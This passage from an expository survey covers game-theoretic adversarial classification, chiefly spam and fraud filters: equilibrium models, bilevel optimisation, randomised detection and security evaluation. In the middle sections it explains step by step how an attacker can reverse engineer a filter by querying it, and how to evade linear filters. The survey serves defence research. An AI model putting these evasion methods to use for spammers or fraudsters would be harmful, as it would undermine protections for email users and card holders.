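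Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, had already announced conditions for a unique equilibrium, but Kanzow later found a flaw in the proof. The argument concerned a matrix that describes how each player's incentives change as either player moves. Brückner and Scheffer had split it into two matrices, shown that all the eigenvalues of each had positive real parts, and concluded that the same was true of their sum. (Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches certain vectors.) That does not follow in general. The matrices

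[1 10; 0 1] and [1 0; 10 1],

with rows separated by semicolons, have no eigenvalue other than 1. Their sum is [2 10; 10 2], whose eigenvalues are 12 and −8.

The corrected proof relies on positive definiteness, a stricter property that addition does preserve. A matrix M is positive definite if zᵀMz is positive for every nonzero vector z. Brückner and colleagues split the original matrix into three parts and showed that one is positive definite and that zᵀMz is never negative for the other two. The sum is therefore positive definite, which is enough for a unique equilibrium.

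They also checked the result numerically by running two algorithms from random starting points on real email. The algorithms always reached the same equilibrium when the condition on λ held, and still did when λ was up to four times too small. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

The other player's costs proved hard to know in practice. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate ρ, which represents the attacker's modification cost and is a main part of the model, by training on the oldest emails and seeing which value worked best on somewhat newer ones. Changing ρ made almost no difference to performance on those newer emails, but it had a much stronger effect on the later test emails. They concluded that ρ is hard to estimate without labelled data from after the change, and fixed it at 8 for one classifier and 2 for the other.

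### Tests on later email

Both papers used the same four collections: 169,612 emails from an email provider, 128,117 from public mailing lists with spam added, 108,178 from the authors' own mail and newsletters, and 75,496 from TREC 2007, a public test set. In the 2011 experiments, Brückner and Scheffer trained each classifier on 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails drawn from the oldest 4,000, and repeated this 20 times with different draws. They divided the remaining emails of each collection into 20 consecutive periods and compared F1 scores in each. This table counts the periods, out of 80, in which the method at the top did significantly better, followed by those in which it did significantly worse:

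| Opponent | Stackelberg, logistic loss | Stackelberg, linear loss | Stackelberg, worst-case loss | Nash, logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 69–6 | 54–6 | 50–8 | 72–0 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 57–5 | 48–6 | 29–0 | 72–0 |
| Earlier worst-case SVM | 30–18 | 23–20 | 10–39 | 40–6 |
| Nash, logistic loss | 16–14 | 17–33 | 2–57 | – |

The game models usually beat the ordinary classifiers. The order of moves mattered much less. The best Stackelberg model and the Nash model split 30 periods 16 to 14, with no significant difference in the other 50. The attacker's aims mattered more than the order of moves, since the Stackelberg model that assumed a purely hostile attacker lost to the Nash model in 57 periods and won in 2.

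On TREC 2007, most methods performed about equally well. Brückner and Scheffer attribute this to the short period over which the emails were collected, which gave spam little time to change. The game models' advantage also shrank as the training set grew, and these models took considerably longer to train. In the 2012 experiments, one of the two algorithms for the Nash models took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training.

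Brückner and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2012 with a Nash version of the SVM, which beat the ordinary SVM in 65 periods and lost in 2. Nash logistic regression beat ordinary logistic regression in 59 periods and lost in 5. But a worst-case SVM, trained on the assumption that an attacker can delete up to 25 words from each spam email, beat the ordinary SVM in 20 periods and lost in 30.

The results show that a filter trained against an imagined attacker can be better at handling the following year's spam. They don't show how well it would do against a spammer who had studied it, because the people who sent the test spam had not studied the filter.

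Brückner and colleagues came closer to that question with a simulated attacker. They trained ordinary and Nash classifiers, then tested each on unaltered emails and on emails that the attacker had changed according to his part of the Nash equilibrium. The F1 scores for logistic regression, averaged over 100 runs, were:

| Collection | Ordinary, no attack | Nash, no attack | Ordinary, attack | Nash, attack |
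|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Authors' mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

The ordinary classifier scored higher on all four collections when there was no attack and lower on all four when there was one. On the email provider's data, the Nash classifier scored 0.033 lower than the ordinary one without an attack and 0.013 higher under attack. If the defender averages these scores, weighted by the chance of an attack, the Nash classifier is worth using on that data only when that chance is above about 72%. On the mailing lists, the threshold is about 14%.

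The comparison may understate the Nash classifier's benefit because the simulated attacker prepared for that classifier and not for the ordinary one.

The simulated changes look plausible. In the 2011 Stackelberg game with logistic loss and ρ at 4, the attacker added an average of 14.6 words to each spam email and deleted 17.6. He added only 1.4 words to each legitimate email and deleted 1.6, although the model penalized changes to both kinds equally. Legitimate emails already had low scores, so he had little to gain from altering them. With ρ at 1,024, he made fewer than two changes per spam email and practically none to legitimate emails.

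### When several responses suit the attacker equally well

In the bilevel problem, the learner prepares for the most harmful of the attacker's best responses. This matters only when the attacker has more than one. *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026) points out that the learner's result is then undetermined until the model specifies how the attacker chooses among them. The defender in the two-by-two filter game had this problem when she was strict exactly three quarters of the time.

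*Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) gives a small example. The leader picks a number x to minimize |x| + y. The follower then picks y between 0 and 1 to minimize −xy. He chooses 1 if x is positive and 0 if it is negative. If x is 0, every y is equally good.

An optimistic leader assumes that the follower breaks the tie in her favour, so she picks x = 0 and expects a cost of 0. A pessimistic leader assumes that he would respond to x = 0 with y = 1, giving her a cost of 1. She does better with x = −0.01, where her cost is 0.01, and better still with x = −0.001. She has no best choice, but she can bring her cost as close to 0 as she likes. The defender in the filter game did much the same when she was strict 76% of the time instead of 75%.

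Such ties cannot affect the 2011 game, because the squared penalty for modifying an email leaves the attacker with a single best position for each one. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) removes that penalty and lets the attacker generate new emails by choosing how likely each word is to appear. The attacker may then have several best responses, and his problem is no longer convex, so the paper develops a solution method that requires neither a unique best response nor convexity.

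The tie in their proof is harmless, however. They construct a second optimal setting of the attacker's word generator that produces exactly the same email as the first, so the learner's loss is the same with either. A tie matters only if outcomes that are equally good for the attacker are not equally good for the defender. For example, a card thief might make the same profit by two routes, one of which costs the card issuer twice as much. Any improvement over the 2011 model could therefore come from the other changes that Benfield and colleagues made.

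The improvement was uneven. They trained on the oldest 2,000 of 68,338 emails from the TREC collections and tested on later years, using a score that counts errors in both classes. Up to 2001, the new model was generally worse than ordinary logistic regression. It did better in later years, and from 2003 onwards at least one version of it beat the 2011 model every year. The versions differed in how many emails the attacker could invent, from 5% to 25% of the number of spam emails in the training data.

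On real and fake Amazon reviews, the 2011 model beat every version from 2004 to 2006. From 2007, at least one version matched or beat it each year, and from 2012 to 2014 all of them beat it. Counting a year as a success if any version wins is generous, since a defender would have to choose one in advance. The best results came from letting the attacker invent few emails (5% or 7.5%). They also depended heavily on where the optimisation started, and were most consistent when the attacker's emails began as imitations of real ones.

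This suggests that the attacker had too much freedom. In *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, Benfield and three of the same co-authors required each altered email to remain similar to the original. Their example is a spam email warning that the reader's account has been compromised. A sensible rewording had a similarity of 0.992 to the original, on a scale where 1 is identical, and gave the attacker a loss of 0.869. A string of random letters had a similarity of 0.735 and a loss of only 0.443. An unrestricted attacker would therefore prefer to send the random letters, but a minimum similarity of 0.9 rules them out.

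The restricted model did better than the unrestricted one on average. On the Amazon reviews, the 2011 model struggled to beat ordinary logistic regression, possibly because it measured changes by straight-line distance, while the new text representation was designed for comparing texts by angle. The comparison again used the settings that performed best in each test year, which makes the new models look better than they are.

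### When the attacker leads

Liu and Chawla (2009), in *A game theoretical model for adversarial learning*, reversed the roles, so that the attacker commits to a way of changing his data and the learner sees the change before she trains. She then trains on the altered data in the ordinary way. The attacker has the harder problem, because he has to predict how she will retrain. Brückner and Scheffer objected that an attacker was unlikely to reveal his plans to the defender in advance.

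He may reveal them just by being slow. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order of play depends on how often each side updates. If a filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find the emails most likely to get past it, and the defender is the leader. If she retrains every couple of hours and they change their emails once a week, the filter adjusts to each batch well before the next one arrives. A sensible spammer would then choose emails with her reaction in mind, which makes him the leader.

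In a zero-sum game, a player never does worse by following than by leading. In other games, either role can be better. In the two-by-two filter game, both players would rather lead. The defender got −1.52 as leader, which left the attacker with 0. If the attacker could lead by committing to attack 24% of the time, the defender's best response would be the lenient filter, and he would get 0.72 while she got −2.4.

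Zrnic and colleagues found the opposite in a simple prediction problem, where both sides can gain if the defender follows. Suppose the defender predicts an outcome from people's features. The true weight is 1, there is no noise, and people can shift their features by up to 2 to raise their predictions. If the defender leads, she cuts the weight to 0.2 to protect herself. People then shift by the full 2, which raises their predictions by 0.4, and her loss is also 0.4. If people lead, they shift by only 1, because a larger shift would make her cut the weight too far. She then chooses a weight of 0.5, so their predictions rise by 0.5 and her loss falls to 0.25.

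They proved a similar result for logistic regression where only people in the negative class alter their features. Neither side does worse when those people lead than when they follow, and sometimes both do better. In simulations, both sides clearly preferred that people lead when people could shift their features by up to 2 and at most half of the cases were positive. When the limit was 1, the order made no difference in the long run. The argument assumes that one side updates much faster than the other, so a spammer and a filter that both change every day would not fit either order.

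## Allowing for what each side does not know

In the games so far, each side knew what the other wanted, and a Stackelberg follower also saw the finished filter. In practice, a spammer has to find out what a filter blocks, and a defender has to guess how the spammer will respond.

### Learning a filter by sending it emails

Lowd and Meek proposed a more limited attacker in 2005. He can't look inside the filter, but he can query it by sending any email and seeing whether it gets through. He starts with one email that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, and he knows at least some of the features the filter uses.

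He doesn't need to learn the whole filter. He only wants a deliverable email that is as close as possible to z, the email he would most like to send. The cost of sending x instead is

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − zᵢ|,

where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Lowd and Meek call a class of filters "ACRE learnable" (for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if some method always finds the cheapest deliverable email in a reasonable number of queries. "Reasonable" means that the number grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the filter and the two starting emails. If the method finds an email that costs at most k times the minimum, the class is "ACRE k-learnable".

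Linear filters with continuous features are easy to attack. The attacker takes a blocked email and changes its features one at a time to match a delivered one. When the verdict flips, he knows that the last feature he changed matters. This takes at most one query per feature. He then finds the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, and twenty queries narrow that interval to about a millionth of its original length. From a point near the boundary, he measures how far he must move each of the other features to flip the verdict. If he must move feature A by 2 units and feature B by 6, A has three times B's weight.

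With this cost function, the attacker needs to change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Suppose feature A has weight 3 and costs 4 per unit to change, feature B has weight 1 and costs 1 per unit, and he has to lower the score by 12. He can change A by 4 units at a cost of 16, or B by 12 units at a cost of 12, so he changes B. Lowd and Meek proved that this method can get as close to the minimum cost as the attacker likes, and that each extra digit of precision takes only a few more queries per feature.

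Yes/no features, such as whether a word is present, are harder for the attacker because he can't change them gradually. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete. But if every change counts equally, he can still find a deliverable email with at most twice the minimum number of changes. He starts from the delivered email and treats every difference from his spam as a change he has made. He undoes any unnecessary change and replaces pairs of changes with a single new one where he can, stopping when neither step works. If some deliverable email had fewer than half as many changes, its most helpful change would do more than his two least helpful ones together, so he would have found a replacement.

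Trying every replacement for every pair of changes would take more than four million queries, since 20 changes form 190 pairs and there are 23,000 candidate words. Lowd and Meek divided the changes into ten pairs and tested only those, which takes about 230,000 queries. This is enough because at least one of the ten pairs must be no better than average.

They tried the method on two spam filters, naive Bayes and a maximum entropy model, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. The attacker could add or remove words from one of three lists: a dictionary of 23,000 words, the 1,000 most common words, or 1,000 random words. The table gives the ratio of the number of changes the attacker made to the minimum needed.

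| Filter and word list | Median changes | Median ratio | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes, random words | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy, common words | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
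| Maximum entropy, random words | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

When the attacker found a word that changed the filter's verdict, he never needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes. He failed to find such a word in 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against the maximum entropy filter. Lowd and Meek thought that a real spammer could usually get around this by altering the subject line or starting from a different pair of emails.

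The cost function counts changed words but not queries. At one test email per second, 9,000 queries take two and a half hours and 261,000 take three days. A spammer with many accounts could send that many in either case, unless the provider noticed. Lowd and Meek did not try to minimise queries, and they expected that knowledge of spam would reduce the number considerably. They left open whether the method would work on a filter that gave noisy answers or was often retrained.

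An attacker may not need to choose his own test emails. Vorobeychik and Li (2014) proved in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* that if a defender can efficiently learn a type of classifier from data, an attacker can efficiently copy the result by observing its decisions. The attacker's task is easier because he knows that some classifier of that type fits the decisions perfectly, whereas the defender may find none that does so for real spam. The copy is accurate on typical emails but could still be wrong about the unusual ones that disguise spam well.

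Some defenders therefore prefer not to rely on the attacker's ignorance. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) assumes that the spammer can read every weight in the filter, and it removes the negative ones so that adding words can't make an email look more innocent. If this stops a fully informed spammer from evading the filter by adding words, it also stops spammers who know less. They then have to write substantially new spam, which is possible but takes more work.

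### Making the filter unpredictable

A defender can also keep the attacker unsure of what she will do by choosing at random. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio study this in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, their game with both attackers and innocent visitors. An attacker who makes attack v gets a reward R(v) whether or not the defender detects him, but he loses c_d if she does. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, plus a penalty for false alarms.

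This fits a malicious app that earns money until the app store removes it. Dritsoula and colleagues point out that it doesn't fit spam, because a blocked email earns nothing.

In one of their examples, each visitor can access a server up to 100 times. Ordinary users access it 20 times on average. One visitor in five is an attacker, who gains 1 per access and loses 120 if the defender flags him. She loses 140 for each false alarm. Neither can settle on a fixed choice. If she always flagged visitors who made 50 or more accesses, he would stop at 49, and she would then want to flag 49 as well. If he always made the same number of accesses, she could flag exactly that number.

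The defender could in principle use any rule for which numbers of accesses to flag, and there are 2^101 such rules. Dritsoula and colleagues proved that she loses nothing by considering only thresholds on the attacker's reward, of which there are 102, including one that flags nobody. The attacker will mix several numbers of accesses only if they all give him the same average payoff. If π(r) is the probability that she flags r accesses, then

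r − 120π(r)

must be the same for all of them, so π(r) has to rise by 1/120 with each extra access. She achieves this by giving each threshold in the range a probability of 1/120. In general, the probability of a threshold is (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)/c_d, the extra reward at that point divided by the cost of detection.

In the game's solution with these numbers, she never flags 23 accesses or fewer. She flags 24 with probability 1/120 and 100 with probability 77/120, or 64%. The other 36% of the time, she flags nobody. The attacker gets 23 on average from any number of accesses between 23 and 100.

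His probabilities must also make her indifferent between flagging a number and letting it pass. Flagging a number r gains her 120 times the probability that he uses it, and loses her 560 times the probability that an ordinary user does (140 times four, since there are four ordinary users per attacker). Over most of the range, he therefore chooses each number 560/120, or about 4.67, times as often as an ordinary user would. Since few ordinary users go above 30, he rarely does either, and so he behaves like one of the busier ordinary users.

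Vorobeychik and Li asked how much a defender gains by switching at random between two given classifiers. Suppose the two disagree on a share Δ of inputs, and the attacker designs an input to get past one of them. He succeeds whenever the defender uses that classifier. If she uses the other, he succeeds with probability 1 − Δ. Her best policy is to use each half the time, whatever their error rates, because he would otherwise target the one she uses more. His success rate is then 1 − Δ/2.

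That is a small reduction if both classifiers are good. Two classifiers that are each wrong about 5% of the time can disagree on at most 10% of inputs, so the attacker still succeeds at least 95% of the time. Two bad classifiers could disagree more and so protect better by this measure, but Vorobeychik and Li call it clearly unreasonable to choose them for that reason. In experiments on the public collection of Enron emails, they trained two classifiers on separate sets of features. Randomising between them made the pair harder to copy when there was little training data, but the benefit faded with more data as the classifiers became more alike.

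They found that the defender should usually just use the more accurate classifier against indiscriminate attacks, in which the attacker tampers with many inputs at once instead of perfecting one.

### When the attacker can try again

These results depend on what happens after a failed attempt. Vorobeychik and Li's success rate is for a single attempt. Even if their two classifiers disagreed about every input, so that an attack worked only half the time, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 97% of the time.

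A much stronger defence has the same problem. If it lets an attack through only 1% of the time, an attacker reaches an even chance of success after 69 attempts, and the 63% calculated earlier after a hundred. Randomising has bought the defender a delay. It protects her only if something stops the attacker from continuing:

- **A limit.** If he gets ten attempts, his chance of success is 9.6%.
- **A cost.** He needs a hundred attempts on average, so he gives up if a success is worth less than a hundred times the cost of one attempt.
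- **Detection.** If each failed attempt carries a 10% risk of a permanent ban, his chance of ever succeeding is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 9%. If every failure leads to a ban, it is 1%.

Dritsoula and colleagues include a term for detection, c_d, in the payoffs. It represents the future attacks that an attacker loses once the defender has identified him. If he can open a new account for free, c_d is close to zero, and he makes the most profitable attack every time, even though he expects the defender to flag him.

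The arithmetic also depends on the defender making a fresh random choice at each attempt. If she made one choice and kept it, resending the same email would achieve nothing. But she would then have a fixed filter with a secret setting, which the attacker could study with queries, as Lowd and Meek describe.

### Several kinds of attacker

The defender does not know which type of attacker she faces. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau assume she knows the possible types and the probability of each. She also knows that type i gains uᵢ(v) if attack v gets through and loses dᵢ(v) if she detects it.

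There are far too many possible classifiers to compare directly. Instead, she sets a limit Gᵢ on the average gain that she will allow each type. If she flags v with probability π(v), type i gets uᵢ(v) − π(v)[uᵢ(v) + dᵢ(v)] on average. To keep this at or below Gᵢ for every type with as few false alarms as possible, she sets

π(v) = the largest of [uᵢ(v) − Gᵢ] / [uᵢ(v) + dᵢ(v)] over all types i, or 0 if they are all negative.

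Lower limits reduce losses to attackers but cause more false alarms. Roussillon and Loiseau proved that the best strategy always has this form, so with five types the defender has to find only five numbers, however many features the classifier uses. She can find them from labelled examples without knowing in advance how common each type is.

Their fraud example uses 284,807 real card transactions, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They replaced the recorded frauds with a simulated thief who gains the amount of the transaction, A, if it goes through and nothing if the bank blocks it. The formula for the probability of flagging a transaction then reduces to 1 − G/A for any amount above the limit G. When a false alarm cost the bank 0.6% of the transaction, the bank flagged a €700 payment with a probability of about 0.9, so G was about €70. When a false alarm cost 7.4%, the probability fell to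 about 0.1 and G rose to about €630.

That example has only one type of thief, so it doesn't show what uncertainty adds. Suppose there is also a second type, who makes €1 payments to check whether stolen card numbers still work. Each successful check is worth €50 to him, and the bank limits his average gain to €20. It must then flag €1 payments with probability (50 − 20)/50, or 0.6. That would annoy many customers, so the bank would probably choose a higher limit for this type. If the bank had not considered him, it would have flagged no small payments, because the first type has no interest in them.

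### Putting probabilities on the attacker's choice

In adversarial risk analysis, the defender treats the attacker's choice as another uncertainty. She assigns a probability to each possible choice and picks the action with the highest expected payoff, instead of looking for an equilibrium. Naveiro and colleagues applied this method to the spam game of 2004, so the defender no longer has to know the spammer's payoffs exactly.

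Like the filter of 2004, theirs works back to the possible originals of the email that arrived. Instead of counting each original fully or not at all, it weights it by the probability that the spammer would have made that particular change. The filter blocks an email x′, if both kinds of error are equally bad, when

P(spam) × Σ P(x → x′) P(x | spam) > P(legitimate) × P(x′ | legitimate).

To estimate P(x → x′), the defender simulates many spammers. For each one, she randomly draws values for his gain from a delivered email, the cost of a change, and the probability he assigns to the filter blocking each version. She then works out his best choice. If 700 of 1,000 simulated spammers would turn x into x′, her estimate is 0.7.

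For example, suppose that an email arrives containing "syntax" and "offer", and that spammers can add at most one word. There are three possible originals:

| Original email | How often spammers write it | Chance of sending it as x′ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.0003 |
| Only "offer" | 0.010 | 0.7 | 0.0070 |
| Only "syntax" | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |

The chance in the last row is zero because no spammer would add "offer" as a disguise. The products add up to 0.0073. If 40% of emails are spam, the left side of the inequality is 0.4 × 0.0073, or 0.0029. If legitimate senders write this exact email with probability 0.004, the right side is 0.6 × 0.004, or 0.0024, so the filter blocks the email. A plain filter would compare 0.4 × 0.001, or 0.0004, with 0.0024 and deliver the email.

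But the probability of spam is only about 55%. If the defender's payoffs were 1 for each correct decision, −1 for missed spam and −2 for blocking a legitimate email, she would need a probability of at least 60% to block the email, so she would deliver it instead.

Naveiro and colleagues tested the filter on the same emails Gallego Alcalá used, with a spammer who could add one of the 54 words to each. Ríos Insua and colleagues report that this attack lowers the accuracy of ordinary naive Bayes to 76.1% and raises the share of spam missed from 19% to 50%. The new filter's accuracy under attack was above 90%, which was better than naive Bayes did on unaltered emails, mainly because of the fall in false positives described earlier.

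As in the 2004 test, the simulated spammer resembled the one the defender expected, because his gains and costs were the averages of the distributions she used. But Naveiro and colleagues also varied the spammer's beliefs about how likely the filter was to block each email. Accuracy stayed above 89% when they drew these beliefs from the family of distributions the filter assumed, and above 87% when they used a different family.

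They compared this with a filter that treated the spammer's beliefs as known. When the spammer behaved almost as expected, the two filters did about equally well, but the one that allowed for uncertainty did worse if the defender had assumed too much of it. When he behaved less predictably, the filter that allowed for uncertainty did better.

If a spammer may change any of the 54 words, each email has 2^54 possible originals, and the method requires the defender to simulate spammers for each. The researchers made this manageable by limiting the number of added words and by sampling the originals.

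The other difficulty is deciding what the spammer believes. His best disguise depends on how he expects the filter to respond, which depends on what he thinks the defender believes about him, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues stop early in this chain and assume that his estimate is centred on the defender's own, with some spread around it. That is a reasonable start, but we can't learn from an experiment with simulated spammers whether real ones think that way.

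### Attackers who make mistakes

An attacker may also know his options and still choose badly. Quantal response models this by making better options more likely instead of certain. If option j is worth Uⱼ to him, he chooses it with probability

exp(λUⱼ) / Σ exp(λUₖ),

where the sum runs over all his options. At λ = 0 he chooses completely at random, and as λ grows he approaches a perfect best response.

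This could repair the 2004 filter's weakness against undisguised spam. In the earlier example, a disguise earned the spammer 17 and sending the email unaltered earned him nothing. With λ = 0.1, he would still send it unaltered about 15% of the time, so the filter would have to account for undisguised spam. With λ = 0.5, the figure is only 0.02%. The choice of λ also depends on the units of the payoffs, since doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ.

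Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, tested how much harm a wrong λ does in computer network defense, rather than in classification. The defender randomizes where to place decoys, and the attacker sees the probabilities and picks a target. The researchers compared a defender who prepares for quantal response with one who solves the usual Stackelberg game. The quantal defender did better in all 144 comparisons, which covered every combination of six assumed values of λ, six true values and four versions of the game.

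In the main game, a network of 16 machines, the advantage was between 0.03 and 0.49 points, while the defender's losses were around 77. The paper also reports gains of 46% to 175%, but these come from 25 other configurations, each with its own payoff scale, and they are hard to reconcile with margins this small.

The advantage arises because the Stackelberg defender wrongly assumed that the attacker would break ties in her favour, which is the optimistic leader's mistake in bilevel problems. Her best strategy left five targets equally attractive to him, and on that assumption she expected to lose 76.92. A quantal attacker divides his attacks equally among the five, so she actually lost about 77.4. In another version of the game, the tied targets differed much more in value to her, and her calculation was off by about 17 points.

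Rahman and colleagues also kept the quantal defender's strategy fixed at λ = 2 and tested it against 18 attackers, many of whom followed other rules. It did better than the Stackelberg strategy against 12 of them and practically tied with it against two. It did worse by 0.12 to 0.24 points against the other four, who usually or always picked a single best target, as the Stackelberg model assumes.

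### Whether the defender needs beliefs at all

All these methods require probabilities that the defender may have no good way to estimate. Game theorists can reply that a minimax strategy doesn't depend on how the attacker chooses. In the server game, Dritsoula and colleagues proved that the defender's equilibrium strategy is also her minimax strategy. So if the attacker is irrational, or is a script that nobody has tuned to her defences, she does at least as well as in equilibrium. Roussillon and Loiseau show the same for their game, on average over the attacker types.

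The guarantee still relies on some knowledge of the attacker. The defender has to know how much she would lose from each attack and, in the server game, what share of visitors are attackers. She does not need to predict which attack the attacker will choose.

Bayesians object that the defender sacrifices too much for this guarantee when she knows something about the attacker's behaviour. If every attacker in the server game runs a script that makes 100 accesses, which ordinary users practically never do, she could flag every such visitor with almost no false alarms. Each attacker would then end up with 100 − 120 = −20. Her equilibrium strategy flags only 64% of them and lets them gain 23 on average, so she gives up 43 points per attacker to protect herself against cleverer attackers who don't exist in this case. Dritsoula and colleagues accept this point and suggest that a defender might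 first pick out the predictable attackers and use the equilibrium strategy on the rest.

In the two-by-two filter game, the strict filter is the defender's minimax choice. If she believes that the chance of an attack is 5%, she expects to lose 2.1 on average with the strict filter and 0.5 with the lenient one, so playing safe adds 1.6 to her expected loss. But if she is wrong and the attacker always attacks, she loses 6 less with the strict filter.

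Averaging over possible attackers sometimes works about as well as preparing for the worst one. Rahman and colleagues compared the two approaches across six values of λ, and the results differed by no more than a hundredth of a point. But all six attackers followed the same rule with different amounts of error, so the defender's uncertainty was much narrower than not knowing what the attacker wants.

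If a defender sees attacks 5% of the time under a strict filter, she can't assume the rate will stay the same under a lenient one, because the attacker will respond to the change.

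## Scoring a classifier after the attacker has adapted

*Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, 2010) ranks classifiers and their features by error rate at the equilibrium of a game, instead of at launch, to account for the attacker's response.

The defender starts by choosing a type of classifier and a set of features. The attacker then picks a transformation T, a rule for altering all his items, and the defender retrains the classifier on the result. She may adjust its weights but not its type or features. The attacker is therefore the leader, as in Liu and Chawla's game, and he wants the T with the highest average profit, W(T). An altered item earns him g(T, x) if it gets past the retrained classifier and nothing if it doesn't, and g decreases the more he alters the item.

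There is usually no formula for the best T, because every T leads to a different retrained classifier. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues estimate W(T) by generating many altered items, retraining the classifier on them and averaging the profit. To find the best T, they use simulated annealing, a random search that works as follows:

1. Start from some transformation and try a random one close to it.
2. If the new one earns more, move to it.
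3. If it earns less, move to it anyway with probability exp(change in W / temperature).
4. Repeat a few hundred times, lower the temperature, and continue until the temperature is close to zero.

The search accepts a loss of 0.05 about 61% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, but less than 1% of the time at 0.01. Accepting losses early lets it leave a transformation that is better than its neighbours when a better one may exist elsewhere.

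The search is slow because each step requires retraining. For classifiers with many features, a shortcut finds the best change to each feature separately. In one test with two features, the shortcut gave an error rate of 0.123, compared with 0.126 at the true equilibrium. In another, it gave 0.034, compared with 0.056.

### How the best feature becomes the worst

Suppose a classifier uses a single number, and half of all items are bad. Legitimate items average 1 on this number, with a standard deviation of 1. The defender can choose among three features, on which bad items average 3, 3.5 or 4 with the same spread. The attacker can multiply all his values by any factor he likes. An item that gets through earns him 1, minus a cost for each unit by which he changed it. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues calculated the equilibrium error rates, and the launch errors follow from the averages:

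| Feature | Average of bad items | Cost per unit of change | Error at launch | Error at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive to fake | 3 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Moderately expensive | 3.5 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Free to fake | 4 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The feature that takes no effort to fake performs best at launch but worst at equilibrium. The hardest feature to fake hardly deteriorates, but it was the weakest to begin with, so the defender does best with the feature of intermediate difficulty.

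Even when the attacker can fake values without penalty, the classifier's error stays well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The attacker can only multiply his values by a common factor, so bringing their average closer to 1 also reduces their spread, and the classifier can look for the resulting cluster. If he halves every value, the best classifier misses 11% of bad items and wrongly flags 34% of legitimate ones, both up from 7% at launch. Most of the added error is in false positives, which don't benefit the attacker. An evaluator who counted only missed attacks would think the feature still worked fairly well.

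The attacker also does almost equally well with either multiplier, getting 11.2% of his items through with 0.6 and 11.5% with 0.4. But the defender's error is 0.18 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. For this reason, Kantarcioglu and Xi's *Adversarial Data Mining* recommends running the search several times and looking at the defender's best and worst results. Here the free feature comes last either way.

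A feature's value depends on more than how hard it is to fake. In a simulation with five features, where 30% of items were bad, a classifier using the two features that were hardest to fake had an error rate of 2.3% at launch. After the attacker responded, its error rate was 29.7%, barely better than letting everything through. With the two features that were easiest to fake, the error rate rose from 7.7% to 12.5%, which was the lowest of any pair after the attacker's response. Bad items varied so widely on the easiest feature to fake that rescaling them did little to disguise them.

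Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues also tried the method on 5,850 applications to an online lender, where the attackers are applicants who lie. A naive Bayes classifier was right about 90% of the time on the original data. Accuracy fell to 72% when improving any of five features, such as the credit score, by one level cost an applicant $500, and to about 61% when every lie was free. The 90% figure overstates the classifier's accuracy, because the researchers had created some of the bad cases themselves, for instance by cutting an applicant's income to a third.

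A defender who dislikes her equilibrium score can change the game. The lender never checked whether applicants owned their homes, and it could make lying about this harder by asking for proof. Kantarcioglu and Xi also suggest choosing different features or a different type of classifier. *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, an earlier paper by Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, gives an example from spam, where words are easy to change but a sender's network address is not. The paper attributes a drop in the share of spam in 2005 to address checks and blocks on email sent directly from home computers.

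### Performance at every attack strength

An equilibrium score is a single number, and it depends on payoffs that the defender may only be guessing. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, avoid guessing how far the attacker will go. They fix his goal and knowledge, vary how much he can change, and plot the classifier's performance at each level as a security evaluation curve. The leftmost point, where the attacker changes nothing, is the ordinary test score.

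In the spam example, the attacker wants to get as much spam through as possible and knows every weight in the filter. He can add or disguise up to n words in each email. For a linear filter, his best attack is to go through the words in order of weight, starting with the largest, adding the innocent ones and disguising the suspicious ones until he has made n changes.

Biggio and colleagues trained eight spam filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000. Four were support vector machines and four used logistic regression, with one of each type for vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words. The score was in effect the share of spam caught, averaged over false positive rates from 0 to 10%. The eight filters scored nearly the same without an attack, so an ordinary test gave no reason to prefer one, but their scores fell at very different speeds as the attack grew stronger.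 Logistic regression with 20,000 words was clearly the best at every attack strength, although all eight scores reached zero by the time the attacker had changed somewhere between 30 and 50 words.

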